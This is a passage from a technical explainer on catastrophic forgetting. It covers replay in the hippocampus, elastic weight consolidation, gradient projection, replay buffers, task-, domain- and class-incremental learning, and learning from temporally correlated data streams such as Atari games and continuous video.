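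Pseudo-rehearsal can also protect behaviour that the old data never required. After learning task A, the two-weight unit in the first section had weights of (0.5, 0.5), so a random input of (1, 0) would give an output of 0.5. Rehearsing this pair would work against task B, which requires an output of 0 for the same input. French also warned that a network with too many pseudopatterns may fail to learn the whole set.

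*Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* (2022) describes a related approach in networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as neurons do. Periods of random noise during training on a new task made the network spontaneously reactivate old patterns, which prevented catastrophic forgetting without stored data.

### Evidence from amnesia and replay

If the neocortex learns gradually from the hippocampus, damage to the hippocampus should affect recent memories more than old ones. McClelland and colleagues cited animal experiments that showed this gradient. In two studies of rats, damage within a day of an experience left performance at chance, while later damage did much less harm. Monkeys were impaired on objects they had learned to choose two or four weeks before surgery, but not on older ones. In some severe human cases, the gradient covered 15 years or more.

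In these experiments, animals with a damaged hippocampus remembered older material better than newer material, which suggests that the neocortical memory had grown stronger while the hippocampus was intact. If the hippocampus and neocortex had held separate copies that both only faded, the animals would never have remembered the older material better. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers disputed graded amnesia.

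Recordings from rats supported the idea of reinstatement. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at a time. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together when it later rested or slept elsewhere, but had not done so during sleep before it explored. At the time, little direct evidence showed that this activity reinstated memories in the neocortex. *Experience reorganizes content-specific memory traces in macaques* (2026) notes that researchers have since found similar reactivation in birds, bats, monkeys and people, but that much of the work concerns recent or isolated memories.

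Replaying recent memories explains how the neocortex learns new things, but protecting old knowledge also requires some practice of older memories. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* (2025) describes a model by Norman and colleagues in which these two kinds of replay happen in different stages of sleep. The network replays recent experiences during non-REM sleep. During REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, it reactivates well-learned memories and repairs the weak ones.

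Recent experiments have tested parts of this account:

- **Blocking replay in rats.** *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026) reports an experiment on four rats that had learned where to find food and then had to learn new locations. A computer detected hippocampal ripples, the brief bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and interrupted them with electrical pulses while the rats slept or rested. This impaired their rapid learning of the new locations. The experiment supports a causal role for ripples in new learning, but it did not test whether they protect older memories.
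- **Reactivation in people who were awake or asleep.** In *Reactivation fails to offer the improvement sleep does* (2025), people who reactivated a memory while awake and then faced interfering material did worse on a later test. In an earlier study by the same group, interference after a nap caused no such drop. Sleep may therefore protect memories in a way that waking reactivation does not, though the comparison spans two separate studies.
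- **Interference in mice.** *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting* (2026) reports that a new experience soon after learning made mice forget. Silencing part of the hippocampus during the new experience prevented the forgetting, while activating it after learning was enough to cause forgetting. The hippocampus can thus contribute to retroactive interference as well as protect against it.

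None of these three experiments blocked the replay of an old memory during new learning and then checked whether the old memory survived. The evidence that replay helps the brain learn is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents catastrophic forgetting.

### Rats that learned two time intervals

In *Modeling time perception in rats*, French and Ferrara (1999) looked for catastrophic forgetting in rats, which have both a hippocampus and a neocortex. They trained 15 rats to press a lever for food. Each trial began with a sound, and the first press after a fixed interval earned a pellet. No food came in 15 per cent of trials, so the time when the rats pressed fastest showed when they expected it.

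Rats were trained on a 40-second interval for 14 days, then on an 8-second interval for 10 days, and then on the 40-second interval again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had first learned it. Earlier work had found that rats took as long to relearn an old interval as to learn a new one, even after repeated switches.

For the next 25 sessions, French and Ferrara mixed trials of both intervals at random. The rats learned to press most at around 8 seconds and again at around 40. When the researchers went back to one interval at a time, the rats adapted much faster than before, so they had kept some of what they had learned.

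The same rats did both schedules in the same order, so they had much more training by the second round. The earlier finding that repeated switches do not speed up adaptation makes practice a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. The shift in pressing from 40 to 8 seconds does not by itself show forgetting, because it is a sensible response to a new reward rule, and the lack of savings is better evidence of forgetting.

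French and Ferrara suggested that rats may store time intervals outside the two-system arrangement. An ordinary backpropagation network reproduced the main pattern, showing no savings after sequential training and recovering rapidly after mixed training. The dot product of its hidden representations for the two intervals was 1.49 after sequential training and 0.61 after mixed training. Part of this difference arose because the hidden units were more active after sequential training, which also raises the dot product.

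### Fast learning of facts that fit

The 1995 theory held that the neocortex learns slowly, but later experiments on rats showed that it could sometimes learn quickly. In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues spent weeks training rats to associate six flavours with six places in an arena where matching food was buried. The rats then had a single session with two new flavours, whose food was buried near places they already knew, and remembered the new pairings the next day. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information* (McClelland, 2013) revised the theory in response.

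Two days after that session, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. Those rats still remembered the old and new places but could not learn additional ones. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned new pairs slowly. The neocortex had apparently absorbed the new pairs within about two days because they fitted a layout, or schema, that the rats already knew. The rats still needed the hippocampus to learn the pairs initially.

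McClelland returned to Rumelhart's network and compared the penguin with a trout that swims like other fish and a cardinal that flies like other birds. Even without interleaving, the network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly and with little interference. It again took longer to learn the penguin, and doing so interfered considerably with what it had already learned. Interleaving reduced interference but slowed learning of all three animals, since each pass included 32 old examples and only two new ones.

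The trout and cardinal were easy cases because their features in the simulation exactly matched those of a known fish and a known bird. The network only had to connect a new name to a representation much like one it already had. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, explain that both facts about the trout push its representation towards those of other fish. The error soon disappears, so the weights that all the animals share barely change. One of the penguin's two facts pulls its representation towards birds and the other towards fish. To correct the remaining errors, the network has to change the shared weights, which damages what it has learned about other animals.

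They made this distinction precise for deep linear networks. Write a new item's features as a list of numbers x, and split it into a part that the network can already represent and a remainder:

x = (x·v₁)v₁ + (x·v₂)v₂ + … + r

Each v is a pattern of features that the network has learned, such as the contrast between birds and fish. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so each dot product measures how much of that pattern the new item contains. The network can learn the part of the item made up of these patterns quickly and without interleaving. The remainder r requires a new dimension, which the network has to learn gradually with interleaving. r is zero for a trout with the same features as a salmon, but large for the penguin, which combines features in a way the network has never seen.

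### Replaying only similar memories

Interleaving everything a person knows with each new fact would take far too long. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen suggested that it may be enough to rehearse one branch of existing knowledge if the new item overlaps with only that branch. Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton tested this on larger image datasets in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning* (2022).

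In one experiment, Saxena and colleagues taught boots to a network that had already learned to recognise eight other classes of clothing. They compared the network's average hidden activity for boots with that for each old class. Sneakers and sandals were the most similar to boots, and were among the classes the network forgot fastest when it trained on boots alone. The researchers therefore rehearsed old classes in proportion to their similarity to boots, and compared this schedule with four others. The table shows the percentage of test images the network labelled correctly.

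| Training schedule | Images per pass | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots only | 6,000 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| All classes, full dataset | 54,000 | 93.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 | 85.2 |
| All classes equally, small sample | 350 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| More boots, old classes equally | 350 | 93.2 | 78.5 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| More boots, old classes by similarity | 350 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 83.5 | 86.4 |

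The similarity-weighted schedule matched full interleaving with about 154 times fewer images per pass. It needed twice as many passes, so total presentations fell by a factor of about 77. The network learned boots equally well under the two small-sample schedules with extra boots, so the similarity weighting mattered mainly for preserving what it had learned about sneakers and sandals.

The method also worked in deeper, nonlinear networks. A 19-layer network that could already distinguish 90 image classes learned to recognise trains with 1,430 images per pass, compared with 45,500 for full interleaving. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (64.1 per cent versus 64.2 per cent), and the total number of presentations fell by a factor of about 95.

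The method saves training time but not necessarily storage. Saxena and colleagues drew the old images from the original training data, so the learner still needed access to a large store. They suggested combining their method with generated examples, as in pseudo-rehearsal. They also had to choose how many images of the new class to include.

They proposed that, in the brain, a new experience makes some neurons in related old memories easier to activate, so those memories reactivate more often during sleep. The simulations did not test this mechanism. In UC Irvine's *Solving algorithm amnesia reveals clues to how we learn* (2022), Saxena suggested that selective rehearsal could help explain why experts learn new things in their field faster than beginners.

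### Why replay cannot make blocks better

In this theory, replay compensates for the order in which experience arrives by turning a block of new experiences into something closer to an interleaved schedule. Even perfect replay would therefore make blocked learning only about as good as interleaved learning.

Some human evidence fits this expectation. McClelland and colleagues noted that people learn arbitrary associations faster at first if they practise each one intensively than if they interleave them, but remember them much less well on a delayed test. *Interleaving facilitates the rapid formation of distributed representations* (2020) reports an advantage for interleaving even on a short timescale, in a task that depends on the hippocampus. This suggests that parts of the hippocampus may also use overlapping representations, which would make the theory's division between the two systems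 less sharp.

Other experiments have found the reverse. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, people tend to learn better from blocks when a task follows succinct rules, and better from interleaving when it does not. Complementary learning systems theory can explain how people retain what they learn in blocks, but not why they sometimes learn better that way.

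## 2013–2022: deep networks and the main remedies

In the early 2010s, machine learning researchers turned to deep networks, which have more hidden layers and learn from far more data than the networks of 1989 but forget in the same way. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) trained networks on one task and then on another. The tasks in one pair used the same images with the pixels rearranged, those in another were similar, and those in the third were dissimilar. For each pair, they tested four types of hidden unit with each of two training methods, running each of the eight combinations with 25 randomly chosen settings.

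The choice of training method mattered more than the type of unit. Networks did best with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at every training step. They learned the new task better and remembered more of the old one. Dropout only reduced forgetting, however, and later work found that it was no longer enough as the number of tasks grew.

In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) moved to harder data, using photographs of 200 bird species and recordings of 100 kinds of sound, with handwritten digits for comparison. In one experiment, a network learned half the classes together and then the rest one at a time. After each new class, they tested it on the first half. They divided its average accuracy across these tests by the accuracy of a network trained on all the data at once, so a score of 1 would mean no forgetting.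 An ordinary network scored 0.060 on digits, 0.020 on birds and 0.016 on sounds. Its accuracy on each new class was 100 per cent just after learning it, which would also happen if it gave every input the newest label.

By then researchers had proposed many remedies, which act on the loss, the gradient step, the training data or the structure of the network.

### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes the weights that matter most for task A harder to change during task B. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added a penalty to the new task's loss:

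L = L_B + (λ/2) × the sum over all weights of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of task A, Fᵢ is its importance for A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

The importance values come from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on A's examples depend on each weight. To compute Fᵢ, the method takes the derivative of each possible answer's log-probability with respect to weight i and squares it. It then averages the squares over A's examples, weighting each answer by the probability the network assigns it. Near a minimum of A's loss, Fᵢ equals the curvature of the loss along that weight, so the penalty approximates the curvature term in the interference formula.

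The two-weight unit from the first section illustrates the penalty. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires 0 for (1, 0). If the loss is half the squared error, the importance of each weight is the square of its input. Suppose the unit learns B first and ends at (0, 0). The importance values are 1 and 0, so the penalty holds the first weight in place and leaves the second free. Training on A then leads to (0, 1), which solves both tasks, whereas training in this order without the penalty ended at (0.5, 0.5).

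In the other order the penalty works less well. The unit finishes A at (0.5, 0.5), and both weights have an importance of 1. Training on B then gives these results:

| λ | Weights after B | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A larger λ only shifts the error from task A to task B. Task A fixes only the sum of the two weights, so a penalty on changes to that sum would let the unit reach (0, 1) in this order too. Such a penalty would require the full Fisher matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, with one entry per weight. *SPARS* (2026) notes that conventional methods of this kind still treat each weight's importance independently.

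Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, rearranging the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. With EWC, it learned new tasks well and retained the old ones. When the rearrangements differed greatly, the network used different weights for each task in its early layers, but the tasks still shared weights near the output, where the labels were the same.

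They also trained networks on ten Atari video games in turn, scoring each game so that human-level play counted as 1. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, but it did not match ten separate networks. To find out why, they added noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, still lowered the score, so the estimate was missing some weight changes that mattered.

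Other groups found smaller benefits. On rearranged digits, Kemker and colleagues measured almost the same retention of the first task with EWC (0.437) as without it (0.434). They point out that the original experiments, unlike theirs, used stored validation data from earlier tasks to limit forgetting. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that Ferenc Huszár questioned in 2018 whether the penalty suits longer sequences.

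When Kemker and colleagues trained networks on bird images and then sounds, or the reverse, EWC's average score across all the classes learned so far was 0.913, compared with 0.600 for an ordinary network. They suggest that EWC works best when two tasks rely on different features. But when the network had to learn classes one at a time, EWC scored 0.087 and the ordinary network 0.085.

### Removing the interfering part of the gradient

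Gradient projection leaves the loss alone and changes the direction of each step. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store the directions in weight space that would change the network's outputs on old examples. They make these directions v₁, v₂, … perpendicular to one another and subtract from each new gradient g whatever lies along them:

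new g = g − (g·v₁ / v₁·v₁)v₁ − (g·v₂ / v₂·v₂)v₂ − …

In the two-weight unit, the output for A's input (1, 1) is the sum of the weights, so the direction to protect is v = (1, 1). After training on A, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and B's gradient is g = (0.5, 0). The dot product of g and v is 0.5, and that of v with itself is 2, so the method subtracts (0.5/2)v = (0.25, 0.25) from g, which leaves (0.25, −0.25). A step against this gradient lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount, so A's output stays at 1. Repeated steps lead to (0, 1), the solution that EWC did not reach.

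The method stores gradients of the network's outputs rather than of its loss, because the gradient of A's loss is zero once the network has learned A, so storing it would protect nothing.

In a deep network the protection is only approximate, because the directions that affect old outputs change as the weights move. Farajtabar and colleagues therefore needed a small learning rate. They trained a network on five tasks made by rearranging the pixels of handwritten digits, and compared their method with EWC and with averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM). A-GEM stores old examples instead of gradients. It computes the gradient of their average loss and, if the new gradient has a negative dot product with it, removes the conflicting part of the new gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent after all five tasks.

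| Method | First task | Last task | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 60.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| EWC | 64.5 | 93.0 | 80.6 |
| Gradient projection | 79.5 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 93.9 | 89.4 |
| Training on data from all tasks so far | 93.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 |

Removing one component of the update prevented most of the forgetting without hurting performance on the last task. This is good evidence that the forgetting comes from the part of the update that changes old outputs, and that a network of this size can learn the new task in other ways.

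The number of harmless directions is limited, though. After the two-weight unit has learned both A and B, every change to its weights alters an old output. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in larger networks: each new task has fewer harmless directions available than the last, training can no longer improve performance on old tasks, and the method works poorly when different tasks have heavily overlapping inputs. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, proves that no method of choosing the updates can avoid some loss when only the output weights learn and two tasks need different values along a direction that both use.

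Storing gradients also takes a lot of memory. Each stored gradient has one number for every weight, or about 90,000 in Farajtabar and colleagues' small network, compared with 784 for a stored image. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), both memory and computation grow with the number of stored gradients multiplied by the number of weights.

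### Replaying stored examples

The simplest form of replay keeps some old examples in a buffer. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, tested it on handwritten digits that arrived two at a time, in five tasks. After each task they stored 100 random images of each new digit, out of about 6,000. Every later training step then used 128 new images and 128 from the buffer, and minimized a weighted sum of the two losses:

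L = (1/N) × loss on new images + (1 − 1/N) × loss on stored images

When the network trains on its Nth task, the new images get a weight of 1/N and the stored images get the rest. During the fifth task, for example, the weights are one fifth and four fifths, so each task counts about equally, as it would if the network saw all five tasks interleaved. Replay therefore corrects the bias that blocked training introduces into the gradient.

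The correction is imperfect because the buffer is a small sample. During the second task it holds only 200 images, and training replays each one about 1,280 times on average over 2,000 steps. A network could learn these images and still lose its ability to recognise others of the same digits. Still, a small buffer often works well in practice. In their 2024 review, van de Ven and colleagues explain that learning something new usually takes more training than retaining it.

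Kemker and colleagues tested a more resource-intensive kind of replay with GeppNet, a network that stores all its training data. When classes arrived one at a time, its average score across all the classes seen so far was 0.818, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary network. Training on the bird dataset took 1,123 minutes, against 15 for the ordinary network, partly because GeppNet processed examples one by one. On rearranged inputs, it kept the first task but failed to learn the later ones. GeppNet also differs from an ordinary network in its hidden layer, so these results do not isolate the effect of replay.

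Some methods generate substitutes for old examples instead of storing the originals, as pseudo-rehearsal did in the 1990s. A second network learns to produce images like those in earlier tasks, and the main network labels them. This works well for simple images but poorly for complex ones, because the second network must also learn the tasks in sequence and produce convincing images.

### Giving each task its own part of the network

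If tasks share no weights, learning one cannot damage another. PathNet, one of the systems that Kemker and colleagues tested, searches for a good route through a fixed-size network for each task. It trains the weights along that route and then freezes them, so later tasks can use them but not change them. On rearranged inputs, PathNet had the best average score, 0.706, compared with 0.594 for an ordinary network. But once it has frozen every route, it can train only a new output layer.

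PathNet also needs a context cue at test time to select the output layer, because each task has its own. Kemker and colleagues therefore left it out of the experiment that introduced one class at a time. Each class would have had its own output layer, so the cue would have revealed the correct class.

A network could instead try to infer the task from the input, but van de Ven and colleagues point out that it would then have to learn to tell apart tasks it never sees together. Separate parts prevent forgetting within each task, but they require the network to choose between tasks, which it must also learn in sequence.

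### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

Researchers often compared remedies without noticing that their tests asked different things of the network. In 2022, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias separated three settings. Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 9:

- **Task-incremental learning:** the test names the task. Given an image and told that it comes from the 2-or-3 task, the network only has to choose between those two digits.
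- **Domain-incremental learning:** the test does not name the task, and the possible answers are the same in every task. The network has to say whether the image shows the first or second digit of its pair, without being told which pair.
- **Class-incremental learning:** the test does not name the task, and the network has to choose among all ten digits.

The researchers ran every suitable method in all three settings, using the same basic network. They assigned the digits to pairs at random and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table shows average accuracy in per cent across the five pairs after training on all of them.

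| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – |
| A-GEM | 98.5 | 87.7 | 65.1 |
| Replay of stored images | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| All digits trained together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Nearly every method works when the task is identified at test time. Even plain sequential training reaches 84 per cent accuracy, because each task has its own outputs. Dividing the same number of weights among five small separate networks gives 99.6 per cent with no forgetting. Most of the more elaborate methods do slightly worse. High accuracy in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a shared network has overcome catastrophic forgetting.

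In the class-incremental setting, EWC is almost no better than plain training. Both score about 20 per cent, which is what a network would get by recognising the last two digits perfectly and none of the other eight. Replay also loses some accuracy, but far less.

Ordinary replay scored almost 24 points higher than A-GEM in the class-incremental setting, although both stored the same number of images. Ordinary replay trains on the stored images directly, so it can reverse forgetting that has already happened. A-GEM only uses them to prevent updates that would increase the average loss on those images.

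On a harder test, with 100 classes of colour photograph split into ten tasks, replay of stored images fell further behind training on all classes together. Its class-incremental accuracy was 37.6 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for joint training. EWC scored 8.2 per cent and plain training 7.7 per cent. Replay of generated images, which had worked well for digits, scored 9.7 per cent.

### Classes that never appear together

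Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suggest that EWC fails in the class-incremental setting because the network is never trained to distinguish classes from different tasks. For example, a network might learn to tell 0 from 1, and then 2 from 3. Even if EWC preserves the first skill perfectly, neither task has taught the network to tell 1 from 2.

The way such networks compute their outputs makes this worse. A network usually turns its ten output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For each image, training raises the score of the correct digit and lowers every other score in proportion to its probability. In a block of 2s and 3s, the correct answer is never 0 or 1, so training only lowers those scores. The network can reduce its loss by favouring 2 and 3 regardless of the image. Replay adds images of 0 and 1 to the same training steps, which raises their scores again and makes the network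 learn what distinguishes a 1 from a 2.

The results of one method in the 2022 comparison support this explanation without replay. The method trains a separate model of each digit's appearance, then gives a test image the label of the model that fits it best. It therefore compares all ten digits when it classifies an image, but never during training. Its accuracy was 93.8 per cent on digits and 46.8 per cent on the 100 photograph classes, better than replay of stored images on both.

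EWC also did poorly in the domain-incremental setting, where five pairs of digits share two outputs. The explanation does not cover this result, because both possible answers appear in every block. Since the pairs share outputs, a likelier cause is that the tasks need conflicting changes to the same weights. Replay, which lets the network adjust those weights for old and new digits together, did much better in this setting too.

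Another proposed explanation for the class-incremental failure is that EWC measures the importance of weights at the end of each task, and these estimates become unreliable as the weights change. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports evidence against this as the main cause. Methods with better curvature estimates still gave nearly all the output probability to the newest task and scored close to zero on earlier ones.

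### How the conclusions have held up

Recent work still regards replay as one of the strongest remedies. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing 19 methods, places it at the forefront of research because old examples directly constrain forgetting. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) also finds replay competitive, but notes that a buffer is a finite substitute for the old data. The network's hidden representations of the stored examples also change during training. Methods that separate tasks by repeatedly adding or dividing network capacity remain hard to scale, and *REDAR* (2026) describes them as impractical when there are many tasks.

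The conclusion that class-incremental learning needs replay or a separate model of each class now looks less certain. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* presents a method that counteracts interference in the network's activity before the weights change. The method needs no stored examples, yet it substantially narrowed a gap between weight protection and replay that earlier researchers had called unbridgeable.

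## 2013–2026: learning from streams correlated over time

Most of the experiments described so far divided training into separate tasks. Many real data streams, such as video, sensor readings and the experience of an agent that learns by acting, have no such divisions but are still correlated over time. Blocked training is the extreme case of this correlation.

### How long the correlation lasts

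A model with a single weight shows how much correlation a learner can tolerate. The output is the weight w itself, and the target is +1 for τ steps, then −1 for τ steps, and so on. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.01, each step moves w one hundredth of the way to the current target:

new w = w + 0.01(target − w)

No value of w fits both targets, and the one with the lowest average loss is 0. Each step multiplies the distance to the current target by 0.99. Once w has settled into a regular cycle, it begins each run of +1s at some value −a and ends it at a. This means that 1 − a = 0.99^τ(1 + a), which gives:

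a = (1 − 0.99^τ)/(1 + 0.99^τ)

| Steps in each run (τ) | Distance from 0 at the end of a run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 |

The weight is a running average of its targets, like the connection in the 1995 argument for slow learning. The harm depends on how long a run is compared with the averaging time, which is roughly 1 divided by the learning rate, or 100 steps here. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0001 would reduce the distance for runs of 1,000 steps to 0.05, but w would then learn a hundred times more slowly.

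Real streams seldom switch on a fixed schedule. Suppose the target instead switches at random, with probability p at each step, so that runs average L = 1/p steps. Such a sequence is a Markov chain, because the next value depends only on the current one. The correlation between successive targets is ρ = 1 − 2p, and for a learning rate η the average squared distance of w from 0 is:

η/(2 − η) × (1 + (1 − η)ρ)/(1 − (1 − η)ρ)

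The first factor is the noise that remains with independent targets, and the second is the effect of correlation. When η is 0.01, the typical distance (the square root of this average) is 0.07 for independent targets, 0.58 for runs with a mean length of 100 steps, and 0.91 for runs with a mean length of 1,000.

For very small learning rates, the second factor approaches L − 1. If a stream's runs average 100 steps, staying as close to the optimum as with independent data therefore requires a learning rate about 99 times smaller and about 99 times as many steps. Strict alternation does better than random order (0.005 against 0.07) because random order still produces some runs by chance.

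### Experience replay in Atari games

Correlated data became a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) described a network that learned to play video games from the screen image and beat all previous methods on six of them. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to 49 games. Its agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

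The network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, training moves this estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over the possible next actions a′

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

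Mnih and colleagues listed several reasons why training a neural network to estimate Q, the value of each action, is unstable. Successive observations are correlated. A small change to Q can change which action looks best, and so change the data the agent collects next. The training targets also depend on the network's own estimates and shift as they do. The researchers steadied the targets by computing them with a second copy of the network that they updated only periodically. They addressed the other two problems with experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had introduced in 1992.

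The agent stores its last million steps in a buffer and trains on small batches drawn from it at random. Consecutive training examples then come from different moments in different games, much as they would in shuffled data. Unlike the buffers for separate tasks in the previous section, this one needs no task labels and discards its oldest contents.

A buffer breaks the correlation only if it covers more time than the correlation lasts. In the single-weight example with runs of 1,000 steps, a buffer of the last 100 targets usually contains only one value, so drawing from it at random changes little. A buffer of the last 10,000 always contains the two values in equal numbers, and the typical distance from the optimum falls to 0.07, the same as for independent data.

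Mnih and colleagues tested the two stabilizing methods by switching them off in five games. They trained each version for 10 million frames, a fifth as long as their main runs, and recorded its best average score.

| Game | Both methods | Replay only | Second network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
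| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

Removing replay lowered the score in every game, and in every game except Seaquest it lowered the score more than removing the second network did. In Breakout the score fell by 97 per cent. These figures overstate the effect of correlation alone, because replay also lets the agent learn from each step several times and average the gradient over a batch.

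### Smooth ordering and leaky memory

Even short runs of similar examples can slow learning. Rahimi Moghaddam, Bu and Honey (2020), in *Learning Representations from Temporally Smooth Data*, trained a small network to classify images of digits or clothing, updating its weights after every image. They cycled through the categories in a fixed order and showed one, three or five images from each before moving on. The images and the learning rate were the same in every condition.

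Longer runs made the network learn more slowly. With ten categories and runs of five images, the network sees 45 other images before a category returns, compared with nine when the category changes with every image, so it has longer to forget. Showing one image from each category in turn also beat random order, as strict alternation did in the single-weight example. The researchers found the same pattern with two loss functions, and with and without the optimizer RMSprop.

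This network was feedforward, which means that it processes each input without any memory of the previous one. The researchers then gave the hidden units a leaky memory, so that part of their activity carried over from image to image:

hidden activity = α × previous hidden activity + (1 − α) × response to the current image

They set α to 0.5. In a further version, a gate reset α to 0 whenever the category changed, which cleared the memory.

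Leaky memory reversed the effect of order, so that smoother data led to faster learning. The gate increased the benefit. A network with both leaky memory and the gate learned more efficiently from runs of three or five images than from random order, and outperformed the feedforward network.

Averaging explains much of the improvement. By the third image in a run, the hidden activity is a quarter from the first image, a quarter from the second and half from the third. Features that all three share, such as the loop of a 9, keep their full strength. Variation that is independent from image to image, such as the slant of the handwriting, has ¼² + ¼² + ½² = ⅜ of its usual variance. When Rahimi Moghaddam and colleagues built data in which neighbouring items shared no such features, the advantage disappeared, and networks with leaky memory learned more slowly than feedforward ones.

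The advantage of averaging inputs remained when the researchers tested the networks on images in random order, so smooth training had improved the weights, and the networks weren't scoring well simply because the test images came in runs. An LSTM, a network that learns what to remember, eventually reached the lowest error on smooth data, but it did worse than the gated network when the test images no longer came in runs.

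A network can therefore learn better from ordered data than from shuffled data, which replay alone could not achieve. But the runs were very short, and every category soon reappeared. The gate also required information about when the category had changed, which an unlabelled stream does not provide.

### Learning from one continuous video

Video stays correlated for much longer. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 24 hours of video in its original order. They joined recordings from head-mounted cameras into one stream and recordings of indoor rooms into another. Given four frames at a time, a network had to predict later frames, the depth of the scene or the type of object at each pixel.

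The researchers scored each network on the stream while it learned and on separate held-out video. The first score measures adaptation to the current scene, and the second measures whether the learning generalizes. They asked whether a network could learn from such a stream at all, and set forgetting aside.

A standard setup did poorly. When the clips were shuffled, successive gradients pointed in largely unrelated directions, but on the continuous stream they were strongly aligned. Gradient sizes differed little between the two.

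Aligned gradients are a problem for optimizers with momentum, such as the widely used Adam. These optimizers follow a running average of recent gradients, typically nine tenths the old average and one tenth the latest gradient. Averaging cancels noise when the data is shuffled, but on a stream, recent gradients are all biased towards the current scene, and the average carries that bias into the next scene. Carreira and colleagues suggested that momentum therefore pushes the weights too far in the wrong direction. RMSprop, which has no momentum, did significantly better than Adam across eight combinations of task, network and prediction distance. Reducing the momentum in a version of Adam recovered part of the difference.

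They also tried updating the weights less often, accumulating gradients over several steps before each update. The table gives their larger network's results on labelling objects, scored by the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A perfect score is 1.

| Steps per update | Score on the stream | Score on held-out video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.251 |
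| 4 | 0.395 | 0.272 |
| 16 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| 64 | 0.232 | 0.274 |

Updating every 16 steps, or about every 2.5 seconds, raised the held-out score by 0.029 but lowered the stream score by 0.155. Networks that updated more often adapted to the room in view. On held-out video, they tended to label objects that were not there.

A high score on the stream is weak evidence of learning. A dummy program that used only the labels of earlier frames, not the images, scored 0.547 when predicting objects one step ahead, higher than any of the trained networks.

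Pretraining made a larger difference than changing either the optimizer's schedule or its update frequency. The held-out score for labelling objects was 0.188 without pretraining, 0.320 after pretraining on ordinary images, and 0.313 after pretraining to predict future video frames. Both kinds of pretraining used shuffled data, so these networks had already learned general visual features in the usual way before training on the continuous stream.

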